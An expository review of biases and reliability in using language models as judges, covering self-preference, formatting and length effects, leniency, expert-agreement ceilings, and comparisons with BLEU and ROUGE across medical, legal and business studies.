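GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers near the top, while the other judges placed them about fifth. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons, but the other judges also ranked Opus first. A simple win rate ignores the other judges' rankings, so it would make Opus look the most biased and the two Qwen models unbiased.

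It is less clear why judges do this. Showing them the models' names reduced the bias by only 0.09 places, so it doesn't depend on labels. Removing the grading criteria left it at 1.26 on a sample of 100 questions. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) credits Panickssery and colleagues (2024) with showing that language models unfairly favor their own text, and Wataoka and colleagues with the broader explanation that judges prefer any text with low perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss that fine-tuning reduces, so it is low when a text is predictable to a model, as the model's own text usually is.

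Familiarity seems to explain only part of judges' preference for their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own outputs with other models' outputs of similar perplexity, using a ratio that is above 1 when a judge favors itself. Among the most predictable texts, the ratio was 1.03 on the medical test HealthBench but 1.48 on a programming test.

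Judges may also favour models that make the same mistakes they do, since Krumdick and colleagues found judges unreliable on questions the judges themselves had answered wrongly. Giving the judge a reference answer helps with this problem, but probably not with a bias towards familiar phrasing. Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing their judges with physicians, so their results show how much the judges disagree but not which of them is right.

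Some judges may favor machine-written text. Genovese and colleagues describe a GPT-4 judge that scored GPT-3.5's summaries above human ones even when people preferred the human ones. Pakull and colleagues report a similar bias in all six judges they tested. When they reversed the order of the two summaries, MedGemma-27B changed its verdict to the model's summary in 32% of cases and to the human's in 2%. But if they started with the human summary first, a judge that simply favored the first summary would produce the same pattern.

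### Relatives, panels and training data

The bias may extend to models from the same company or family, but the evidence is weaker. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but this figure includes each judge's own answer. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the only models each judge graded from its own family were smaller than the judge. Compared with the other judges, Gemma gave its family a win rate 3.8 points higher and Llama 2.6 points higher, while Qwen gave its family a win rate 2.8 points lower. In astronomy, Claude scored OpenAI's two open models higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 did.

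The simplest correction for self-preference is to use a judge unrelated to any of the models being compared. Another is to use a panel of judges from several model families. Genovese and colleagues review a study in which a panel of smaller models agreed with people better than GPT-4 did, and at a lower cost. A panel reduces the effect of self-preference but doesn't remove it. GPT-5.6 Sol's bias of 2.94 places improves its average rank by 0.37 in a panel of eight judges, and would improve it by 0.98 in a panel of three. Leaving out each model's verdicts on its own answers avoids this, although the models are then judged by slightly different panels.

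Self-preference favors a general model when the judge is the same model or a close relative. This is common because teams often compare their tuned model with a leading commercial one and use a commercial model to grade both. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a tuned medical model of 8 billion parameters. Doctors preferred the tuned model's summaries for factuality 47% to 25%, while GPT-4o's ratings differed markedly from theirs. Kocaman and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o recognized and favored its own answers. But they also write that GPT-4o preferred the tuned model, so it is unclear in which direction its ratings differed from the doctors'. The doctors also worked for the company that sells the tuned model.

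Self-preference can help a tuned model if the judge, or a related model, wrote the training answers, because the tuned model has learned the judge's phrasing. Researchers call this preference leakage. In the clinical dialogue study, ChatGPT wrote the training answers and the related GPT-4 was the judge, but GPT-4 gave the tuned model slightly lower grades. With only 20 cases, that doesn't rule out leakage. In the electrocardiography and study-abroad comparisons, the judge and the model that wrote the training answers came from different companies.

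The judge in the agricultural study, Qwen2.5-72B, came from the same family as AgriGPT's base model and Qwen2.5-Max, the runner-up shown with AgriGPT. AgriGPT led GPT-4o by only 5%, and a small family preference could account for that lead.

### Formatting, tone and citations

Judges can also reward an answer for looking well organized. Soumik presented the same content as plain prose and in markdown, the markup chatbots use for headings, bold text and bullet points. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Every judge except Llama scored higher for markdown than for length, and Llama's two scores were about equal.

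Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it is reasonable. To estimate how much, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73% to 97%. Two people are too few to set a standard, and experts who have to find a dose quickly might like bullet points more. But the gap between these two people and the four judges is wide enough to suggest that those judges are biased.

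Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the score to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude. Converting every answer to plain text before grading should work better, because it removes the differences in formatting.

In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, the GPT-4 judge had a reference but still gave high accuracy scores to well-structured answers with important errors, such as a wrong inheritance pattern. It also marked down cautious or imperfect phrasing more than clinicians did. Experts often hedge for good reason, so a judge with this bias would score a confident answer above a properly uncertain one.

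Citations are harder to assess. Two of Ansari and colleagues' five criteria, source quality and verifiability, reward an answer for its sources. This is legitimate if the sources exist and support the claims, but a judge that can't look them up can only assess how credible they appear. To measure this bias, one could add invented references to a copy of an answer and see whether its grade rises.

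These preferences usually favor general chatbots, whose makers train them to produce polished, formatted replies. A model tuned on short textbook answers tends to stop producing such replies. But tuning on formatted answers, like those in the study-abroad data, can also teach a model to format its own.

### Severity and leniency

A lenient judge grades higher than experts do, and a severe one grades lower. Both biases are easy to measure by having experts grade a sample of the same answers and comparing the average grades.

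In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked language models' attempts at a Polish legal exam. Its scores for style and language were close to the examining committee's, but it gave much higher scores for substance and missed many legal and logical weaknesses. It also barely distinguished good attempts from poor ones.

D'Souza and colleagues call a judge's reluctance to criticize "optimism bias". To test for it, they deliberately damaged answers to scientific questions, which should have lowered the grades. For example, they added a sentence about an American basketball victory over France to an answer about nitrogen fixation in the Pacific. Subtler changes included wordy, redundant phrasing or a plausible closing sentence that did not belong. They found that the open models they tested were unexpectedly fragile as judges of such answers, and they trained a small Llama model to be more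 critical.

Not all LLM judges are lenient. DeepSeek R1 was too strict with the tuned electrocardiography model. The judge in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into four clearly defined categories. It agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time and was neither more generous nor harsher than they were overall.

A constant error in a judge's scores is easy to correct by subtracting the average difference between its scores and the experts' grades. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them above 94% of competing answers. It graded severely overall, so its preference for its own answers appeared only in the ranks.

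A judge that compresses the scale does more harm than one that adds a constant to every grade. Suppose experts would give two models averages of 5 and 7 out of 10. A judge that adds 2 points to every grade gives 7 and 9, which leaves the gap unchanged. A judge that moves every grade halfway to 10 gives 7.5 and 8.5, which halves it. If the judge's random errors stay the same size, an evaluator needs four times as many questions to detect the smaller gap, and subtracting a constant from the grades can't restore the lost precision. Compression therefore helps the weaker model, whether it is general or tuned. A strict judge that fails answers for leaving things out, however, is likely to hurt a terse tuned model.

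### When biases cancel out

Defenders of LLM judges can argue that none of this matters for a ranking, because the same judge grades every model. The argument is right about some biases. Suppose a judge's average grade for a model is

grade = quality + b + w × f

where b is the judge's general leniency, f is the model's average on some irrelevant feature, such as padding, and w is how much the judge rewards that feature. The difference between models A and B is then

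grade A − grade B = (quality A − quality B) + w × (f of A − f of B)

When one judge scores two models, its leniency cancels out of the comparison unless grades bunch up at the top of the scale. A bias tied to some feature of the answers cancels only if both models' answers have the same amount of that feature. Otherwise it favours one model, even if the judge applies it equally to every answer. Self-preference never cancels between the judge's own model and another, because only one of them wrote the judge's kind of text.

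On the physicians' questions, doubling an answer's length went with a score 0.59 points higher on the five-point scale. In the electrocardiography study, Claude's answers were about 1.4 times as long as the tuned 70B model's. At that rate, the difference would add about 0.3 points, while Ansari and colleagues' second-best and sixth-best models differed by only 0.25. Some of the 0.59 is surely deserved, and DeepSeek R1 marked answers as correct or incorrect, which leaves less room for length bias. Even so, a difference in length alone could reorder models that are close in quality.

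Judges' biases usually don't hide large differences in quality. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models, controlling for length, and all three produced the same ranking. Neither Claude nor Mistral ranked itself first. But Mistral Large placed itself only 2 points behind Claude 3 Opus, whereas the gap was 8 points with GPT-4 as judge and 15 with Claude. A slightly stronger self-preference would have put Mistral ahead of Claude in Mistral's own ranking. Agreement between judges also doesn't rule out a bias they all share.

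The argument works best for versions of one model tuned on answers of similar length and format, when the judge is unrelated to them and sees the answers in random order. It works worst for a general model against a domain-tuned one, because tuning changes length, formatting and phrasing together. An evaluator can check such a comparison by stripping the formatting, grading only pairs of similar length and adding a judge from another company. If the general model's lead disappears, its style probably accounted for much of that lead. However, matching by length also discards questions on which a longer answer was better because it was more complete.

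## How far experts agree and what a correlation with them shows

Whether a judge's preference counts as a bias depends on what experts think of the same answers, and experts often disagree. In one case, two business experts graded a language model's memo on whether a German grocery chain should expand into Italy. On five qualities, each scored from 1 to 5, one expert gave 5, 2, 5, 5 and 4, and the other gave 3, 1, 2, 2 and 1. No judge could match both, so a low correlation with experts may come from the judge's errors or from disagreement among the experts.

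### EuroExec

The memo is one of 2,478 answers that *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) collected from six leading models. For the study, 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own work. A typical question describes a European company's problem in about 200 words and asks for a decision. It comes with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. The experts had to rewrite each question or checklist until a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the items.

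Two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored the five qualities (the rubric), marked each checklist item as met, partly met or missed, and ranked the six answers by preference. The grading took more than 4,000 hours. Arnal and colleagues give the average length as about 7,500 words, but that is probably the total for the six answers to a question, since an expert needed about five hours for all six and the grocery memo has only about 500 words. Length was barely correlated with the rubric score (0.09) or the checklist score (0.11).

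Kendall's tau between two experts' preference rankings of six answers averaged 0.34, which means they agreed on the order of about ten of the 15 pairs, compared with seven or eight by chance. The LLM judge, DeepSeek V4-Pro, comes from a company with no model in the comparison. Its tau with a single expert was 0.47, which means they agreed on about eleven pairs.

The experts did agree on large differences. For 33 questions, the person who wrote the question also wrote an answer, and other experts graded it blind alongside the six models' answers. They preferred it to all six in 74% of rankings.

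Arnal and colleagues calculated BLEU and ROUGE on 32 questions with expert-written answers. The ROUGE version is the one for texts of several sentences. The table compares these scores with the average rubric scores from the experts and the judge:

| Model | Experts, 413 questions | Judge, 413 questions | Experts, 32 questions | ROUGE-L, 32 questions | BLEU (0 to 100), 32 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
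| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 4.15 | 0.43 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 3.78 | 0.41 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 3.68 | 0.43 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 3.57 | 0.41 | 3.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 3.30 | 0.41 | 3.5 |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 3.10 | 0.36 | 2.4 |

For single answers, Pearson's correlation with the experts' average rubric score was 0.27 for BLEU and 0.37 for ROUGE. Arnal and colleagues conclude that neither is useful for ranking models like these. But when the overlap scores don't match the experts' order, they more often tie two models than reverse them. Of the 15 pairs of models, ROUGE orders ten as the experts do, reverses one and ties four. BLEU also orders ten as the experts do, but reverses two and ties three. Half of the correct pairs include Mistral Large, which both scores put last. GPT-5.5, Gemini and GLM have identical overlap scores,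 although the experts rated them up to half a point apart.

The judge ranked all six models in the same order as the experts. Its average score across the six also matched theirs, at 3.65, but its scores spanned 1.82 points, while the experts' spanned only 1.10.

### Does a wide spread raise agreement?

Arnal and colleagues argue that the judge's higher agreement with experts is an artefact of this wide spread. But a wider spread alone can't raise Kendall's tau, which depends only on order. Doubling every gap between the judge's scores would leave both tau and Pearson's correlation unchanged. A wider spread might produce fewer ties, which can affect tau, but the judge's advantage is just as large in preference rankings, which have no scale to stretch.

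The spread does matter to anyone who wants to know how much better one model is than another. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge ranked two kinds of program code in the same order as a human rater, but the gap between its scores was 2.8 times the gap between the rater's. That comparison used one rater and 20 pairs. The judge in either study could mislead a buyer weighing quality against price, even though it ranks correctly.

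### The limit that rater noise sets

Noise in the single experts' scores is a better explanation for the judge's higher agreement. Suppose each expert's score is the sum of a view that experts share, T, and a personal error, e:

X = T + e

If the errors are unrelated to T and to each other, and equally large for all experts, the correlation between two experts is the shared part of the variance:

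r = var(T) ÷ (var(T) + var(e))

For EuroExec's rubric scores, r is 0.29. Now imagine a perfect measure that always gives T. Its covariance with one expert's score is var(T), because the error is unrelated to T. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

correlation with one expert = √(var(T) ÷ (var(T) + var(e))) = √0.29 = 0.54

Averaging two experts halves the error variance, from 0.71 of the total to 0.355. The shared part is then 0.29 ÷ (0.29 + 0.355) = 0.45, and its square root is 0.67. Even a perfect measure would therefore reach only 0.54 with one expert and 0.67 with the mean of two. Against that limit, ROUGE's 0.37 is a little over half of what was possible, and BLEU's 0.27 is 40%. (The comparison is rough because the overlap correlations come from only 32 questions.)

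*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) derived these limits for essay marking and tested them by simulation. With very noisy markers, agreement between two of them was only 0.48, but a scorer that knew every essay's true score agreed with their average at 0.80, close to the 0.81 the formula predicted. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) checked a related formula on real ratings that about 80 people gave to 140 recordings of spoken English. The formula predicted a correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the group's average, and the measured correlation was 0.62.

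Kendall's tau has a similar limit. If scores follow a normal distribution, tau equals (2/π) × arcsin(r), so a tau of 0.34 between two experts corresponds to an r of 0.51. The limit on r is the square root of that, 0.71, which converts back to a tau of 0.51.

| What the experts did | Tau, two experts | Tau, judge and one expert | Estimated limit with one expert | Tau, judge and mean of two experts |
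|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by preference | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Scored the rubric | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Marked the checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The judge agrees with one expert more than a second expert does, but less than a perfect measure would. It also agrees more with the mean of two experts than with one, as we would expect if averaging removes noise. Some experts are stricter than others, which affects their scores but not how they rank answers to the same question. This is partly why the r of 0.51 is higher than the 0.29 for raw rubric scores.

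These limits depend on the assumptions. If all experts are impressed by a confident tone, the formula includes this bias in their shared view, and a judge with the same bias will agree with them more. If two experts disagree because two strategies are both defensible, their disagreement isn't an error, but averaging hides it. Arnal and colleagues rightly object that a judge's single verdict loses this information.

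LLM judges' errors may not be independent either. In *DEER* (2025), averaging the scores of five judges raised reliability from 0.38 to 0.76, about as much as the formula predicts. But reliability here means only that the judges agree with each other. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found that averaging several LLM judges' scores brought them only slightly closer to people's ratings, and suggests that the judges' errors are less independent than people's.

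### Why beating human agreement is a low bar

Many researchers treat agreement between people as the upper limit for a judge. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls it the practical ceiling for an automated scorer on subjective rubrics. The derivation shows that this limit applies only to a judge as noisy as a single person.

The opposite mistake is to be too impressed when a judge passes this supposed ceiling. Papers often compare the correlation between a judge and the average of many people with the correlation between two individuals, although the average contains much less noise. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 managers rated ten business decisions by Gemini 2.5 Pro on four qualities. Spearman's correlation between two managers averaged 0.16, while the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, correlated at 0.72 with the mean of all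 16. By the formula, one manager should correlate at about 0.34 with the mean of the other fifteen, and a perfect measure at about 0.87 with the mean of all 16. The judge did well, but 0.34 is a fairer comparison for its score than 0.16. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* does compare each person with the average of the others. GPT-5 was closer to the group's average than 29 of 36 people were, and about as close as the average of two people.

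In EuroExec, a judge that never read the answers could agree with experts better than experts agree with each other. It would only need to rank the models in the same order on every question, from Fable 5 down to Mistral Large. The models' published average ranks imply that this fixed ranking would have a Spearman correlation of 0.52 with a single expert, or a Kendall's tau of about 0.41. This is higher than the 0.34 between experts because the fixed ranking contains no noise.

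DeepSeek's 0.47 is only slightly better than the fixed list. Much of its agreement may therefore come from recognizing how well each model generally writes, and less from assessing the particular answer. An evaluator could test this by subtracting each model's average score from its individual scores before calculating the correlation. The experts agree on more than the general order of the models. If they agreed only on that order, tau between two experts would be about 0.21.

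### Agreement in other studies

How much experts agree varies enormously between studies:

- In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts rated analyses of financial reports, and their agreement was close to what chance would produce.
- In *RAVEL* (2026), pairs of writing experts who scored texts by language models had a Pearson correlation of 0.87.
- In *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026), the reliability of the average rating of long reports was 0.76. If each average came from two annotators, that implies a correlation of about 0.61 between them.

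Part of the variation in agreement comes from the texts. The finance study calculated agreement separately for each model, and one model's answers probably differ less in quality than those of several models, so the same amount of noise lowers the correlation more. Agreement also depends on the scoring task. In EuroExec, the correlation between two experts was 0.52 on the checklist but 0.29 on the rubric. The two experts who disagreed sharply about the grocery memo gave it similar scores on the checklist, 2 and 1.5 out of 8.

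In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), an LLM judge of long research reports agreed more with researchers who knew the general area than with specialists in the exact topic. When the specialists reviewed their disagreements with the judge, they usually considered them subjective and did not switch to the judge's answer. Validating a judge against generalists may therefore overstate how well it would agree with specialists.

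Even averages over a panel can conflict. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Ask Me Like I'm Human*, compared two panels that rated five systems' summaries of basketball games on the same questions. The panels' average scores for coherence correlated at −0.59. The first panel rated a template system the most coherent, and the second rated it the least coherent. Votes by three language models agreed almost perfectly with the second panel, which Huidrom and Belz take as a sign that the second panel was right. Agreement across only five systems is weak evidence, and the language models and the second panel could both be scoring formulaic text low.

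### From single answers to model rankings

Agreement is usually higher on model rankings than on individual questions because errors on different questions partly cancel. Suppose the better model's answer scores higher on 60% of questions, and the errors are independent. Over 101 questions, that model has a 98% chance of scoring higher on most of them. If the models are closer and the better one scores higher on only 52% of questions, the chance falls to 66%. But if the scoring method rewards the weaker model's style, so that the better model scores higher on only 45%, the chance is 16% over 101 questions and about 2% over 413.

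Correlations with human ratings can be higher for system averages than for single responses. In translation, *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* cites correlations for BLEU above 0.9 on systems and below 0.5 on single segments. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and LLM judges rated how guarded 300 responses were. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for single responses and 0.78 when averaged for each of the 25 models. For deference, the correlation was only 0.14 for single responses, and agreement remained poor for the averages.

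Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether ROUGE still agrees with human ratings when systems have similar scores. Over all pairs of summarization systems, Kendall's tau between ROUGE-1 and human ratings was 0.45 in one dataset and 0.73 in another. When they kept only pairs less than 0.5 ROUGE points apart, the average improvement reported in papers on the same task, tau fell to 0.08 and 0.0. These values are uncertain because there were few such pairs and the human ratings may have been too noisy to order them correctly. But most of ROUGE's agreement with human ratings clearly came from pairs with larger gaps in ROUGE score.

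*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* estimates that ROUGE scored the worse of two summarization systems higher in 30% of pairs, and that nearly all of these errors came from bias and would remain even with an unlimited test set.

### How many questions a ranking needs

Noise is the main obstacle with expert ratings. Arnal and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller samples from their 413 questions and tested the difference between each model and the one ranked just below it. With about 100 questions, the median p-value was below 0.01 for every pair, and they consider 150 more than enough for a reliable ranking.

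A median describes a typical sample, so some samples will do worse. Judging by the p-value on all 413 questions for the pair of models that is hardest to separate, a new sample of 100 questions would separate that pair at the 5% level about two times in three, and a sample of 150 about five times in six. With 32 questions, the number used for BLEU and ROUGE, even the experts' ratings would separate the pair only about one time in four. On the 33 questions with expert-written answers, Gemini solved a larger share than Claude Opus, and Mistral a larger share than GLM, the reverse of the full results.

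These numbers apply to rubric gaps of at least 0.13 points with two experts per answer. Smaller gaps need more questions. The true numbers may also be higher because each expert graded many questions, so the ratings are not fully independent.

Detecting very small differences between systems takes more human judgments than any realistic budget would cover. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* estimates that detecting a difference of 1 point out of 100 between translation systems takes at least 10,000 judgments, even if annotators make no errors, because the quality of each system's translations varies so much from sentence to sentence.

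For a given number of expert gradings, more questions are usually better than more experts per question. With EuroExec's correlation of 0.29, the error variance of a model's average score is about 22% lower with one grading on each of 400 questions than with two on each of 200. But estimating how noisy the gradings are still requires a second expert on some answers.

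## Which scores follow expert judgement

Arnal and colleagues found that their LLM judge followed business experts more closely than BLEU or ROUGE did. Other teams have also compared overlap metrics, LLM judges and experts on the same texts, and found that the judge's lead ranges from very large to almost nothing.

*Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* covers answers about complex lymphatic anomalies, a group of four rare diseases. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) collects 16,041 expert judgments of answers to medical questions in English and Chinese. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) covers written solutions to German law exam cases. *Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Biomedical Query-Focused Summarisation* (Hijazi, Mollá and colleagues, 2024) uses answers from BioASQ, a yearly contest for systems that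 answer biomedical questions. *Beyond BLEU* (Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues, 2025) compares overlap scores with an expert's ratings of answers about plants, but tests no LLM judge.

Yim, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, examined case summaries and treatment recommendations rather than answers to questions. The texts were for tumor boards, the hospital meetings where cancer specialists agree on a patient's treatment.

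| Texts | Date | Number of texts; experts | Judge | Shown to the judge | Judge's correlation | BLEU | ROUGE | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-disease answers | April 2026 | 150; 3 physicians | GPT-4 | Reference answer | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.33 (L) | 0.24 |
| Skin questions, English | September 2025 | 300; 2 dermatologists | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Reference answers | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.20 (L) | – |
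| Skin questions, Chinese | September 2025 | 300; 1 medical graduate | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Reference answers | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.38 (2) | – |
| Wound questions, English | September 2025 | 279; 2 doctors | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Reference answers | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.15 (L) | – |
| German law cases | May 2026 | 45; 3 reviewers each | GPT-5.4-mini | Reference solution, rubric | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Biomedical questions | August 2024 | about 1,000; BioASQ's experts | GPT-3.5 | Reference answers | 0.26 | – | 0.24 (2) | – |
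| Botanical questions | September 2025 | 100; 1 biodiversity expert | none | – | – | 0.22 | 0.29 (L) | – |
| Tumor-board summaries, mixed cancers | June 2026 | 212; oncologists | GPT | – | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 | – |
| Tumor-board recommendations, lymphoma and prostate cancer | June 2026 | 166; 1 doctor | GPT | – | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.27 | – |

(The letter or number after a ROUGE score gives the version. A dash marks a score that a study did not report or a detail that its main text does not give.)

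Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows, because the rows use different correlation measures. The rare-disease and biomedical figures are Spearman correlations, and the legal and botanical ones are Pearson correlations. The rest are averages of Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, and are a little lower because Kendall's tau is usually the smallest of the three.

The rare-disease result is fairly typical of medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies, 13 of which reported a correlation between judge and experts. The median correlation was 0.69, with a range of 0.40 to 0.94.

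### How much the answers differ in quality

Correlations also fall, sometimes sharply, when the answers are similar in quality. Suppose a judge's grades correlate at 0.76 with true quality. By the formula from the previous section, real differences in quality make up 0.58 of the variance in its grades, and errors make up 0.42. If the same judge then grades answers whose quality has half the standard deviation, the variance due to quality falls to a quarter, about 0.14. The correlation falls to √(0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.42)) = 0.50, even though the judge's errors are no larger.

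Some of the figures in the table are probably low because the expert ratings varied little. The botanical answers averaged 4.74 out of 5 for accuracy, which left few differences for any score to detect. At one regional cancer center in the tumor-board study, oncologists gave 91% of the case summaries a 4 or 5 overall, and no automatic score, including the judge, had an average correlation above 0.08 with their ratings. For treatment recommendations at the same center, which averaged only about 2 out of 5, the judge's correlation was 0.52.

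The rare-disease answers, by contrast, ranged from excellent to badly wrong, and the three physicians agreed closely on which were which. The reliability of a single physician's ratings was 0.85, which implies about 0.95 for the average of three. A perfect measure could have reached a correlation of about 0.97 with that average. GPT-4's 0.76 is well below this, and unlike in EuroExec, disagreement among the experts can't explain the gap.

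### Accuracy in rare-disease answers

The rare-disease study used 25 common questions, each answered by seven models. The physicians rated only factual accuracy, from 1 to 5, without knowing which model wrote each answer. GPT-4's answers scored highest, at 4.77, so the study used them as the reference answers and compared scores on the other six models' 150 answers.

Both GPT judges agreed well with the physicians, with correlations of 0.758 for GPT-4 and 0.727 for GPT-4o. Four smaller open models reached 0.51 to 0.61. Without the reference answers, GPT-4 and GPT-4o still reached 0.66 to 0.70 (the paper's text and results table give slightly different figures), but DeepSeek-R1-14B fell from 0.51 to 0.18. GPT-4 may have benefited from comparing answers with its own writing, but this can't be the main reason it did so well, because its correlation was also high without the references.

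The scores also differed in how they ranked the models:

| Model | Physicians | GPT-4 as judge | ROUGE-L | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 3.53 | 3.68 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.43 | 3.28 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.40 | 3.08 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Gemma2 | 2.95 | 3.12 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA3.2 | 2.93 | 2.60 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2.64 | 2.52 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

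Six models make 15 pairs. GPT-4 ranked 14 of them in the same order as the physicians, and GPT-4o ranked all 15 that way. ROUGE-L matched the physicians on 11 pairs, BLEU on 10 and METEOR on 9, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance. The physicians rated some pairs almost equally, so GPT-4o's perfect result probably includes some luck.

Gemma2 scored lowest on all three overlap metrics, below a model that the physicians considered less accurate. Its METEOR score was especially low compared with its ROUGE-L score, which suggests that its answers were short. Short answers lose more on METEOR than on ROUGE-L, even if they are accurate.

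### A smaller gap in MORQA

Judges had a smaller lead in MORQA, and no lead in one part of it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Chat answered patients' questions about skin problems and wounds, with photographs attached. For English answers, doctors rated overall quality as 0, 0.5 or 1 and could depart from the reference answers. On skin questions, the judges' scores had an average correlation with the doctors' ratings of 0.41 for Gemini and 0.38 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.20 for ROUGE-L. BLEURT, the older language model trained on human ratings, also reached 0.38, so a metric can improve on word matching without using a large chatbot.

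On the Chinese skin questions, ROUGE-2 reached 0.38, the same as all three leading judges. One likely reason is that Yim and colleagues asked the rater, a graduate of a Chinese medical school, to grade whether each answer was consistent with the reference answers. An overlap score comes closer to measuring that consistency than to measuring overall quality.

The tokenizer may also have helped ROUGE-2, because it splits Chinese into single characters and many Chinese words have two. ROUGE-2 therefore works much like a comparison of whole words, while ROUGE-1 also credits characters shared by unrelated words. This would explain why ROUGE-1 reached only 0.17 and ROUGE-L 0.12 on the same answers. But neither explanation holds everywhere. On Chinese wound questions, with the same rating task and tokenizer, ROUGE-2 reached 0.15 and GPT-4o 0.39.

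The judges depended heavily on references. With one reference answer, GPT-4o's correlation on English skin questions was 0.42 and Gemini's was 0.44. With none, the correlations fell to 0.18 and 0.14, below ROUGE-L's, even though the judges were then given the patients' photographs. Two more references helped on wound questions, where Gemini's correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.37, but slightly lowered both judges' correlations on skin questions. Yim and colleagues suggest that the skin references may have varied too much.

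### The rule for ties

MORQA also includes a test on which the LLM judges did much better than the other metrics. For each pair of models, Yim and colleagues checked whether a score gave the same outcome as the expert: a win for one model, a win for the other, or a tie. On Chinese skin questions, GPT-4o matched the expert 54% of the time. ROUGE-2 matched only 27% of the time, which is worse than guessing among three outcomes, even though its correlation with the expert was equal to GPT-4o's.

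The treatment of ties probably explains much of this. The judges, like the expert, chose among 0, 0.5 and 1, so they often gave two answers the same grade. Overlap scores are almost never exactly equal, and Yim and colleagues counted any difference below 0.05 as a tie.

The 0.05 threshold is too wide for BLEU. GPT-4o's answers to English wound questions averaged a BLEU of 0.06, so an answer scoring 0.02 would count as tied with a typical one. The threshold may be too narrow for ROUGE-L, which averaged 0.45 on the same answers. Two equally good answers can easily differ by more than 0.05, and one is then counted as the winner even though the expert judged them tied.

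A fairer test would use the validation questions to set a threshold for each score, so that each score produced as many ties as the experts did. Another option is to use only the pairs in which the experts preferred one answer. Until someone runs one of these tests, the correlations are better evidence than the percentages, and they show a smaller lead for the LLM judges.

### Where overlap keeps up with the judge

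Overlap metrics did best in German law, where METEOR's correlation with the reviewers' average grade was 0.72 and the LLM judge's was 0.76. With only 45 solutions, the 95% interval for the judge's correlation is about 0.60 to 0.86, so the study can't show that the judge was better.

German law students learn to write solutions in a fixed order. They name the legal rule, define its elements, apply each element to the facts and state the result. A good solution also has to cite particular sections of the statutes. Any correct solution therefore needs much of the wording in the reference solution, unlike a correct answer to the question about the raised ST segment.

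Nagl and colleagues checked whether the judge was rewarding solutions for resembling the reference, and found that it gave solutions with high overlap slightly fewer points than the human reviewers did. Length alone was not enough for a high score either. The judge gave some solutions of more than 2,000 words, mostly by leading commercial models, at most half marks for legal analysis.

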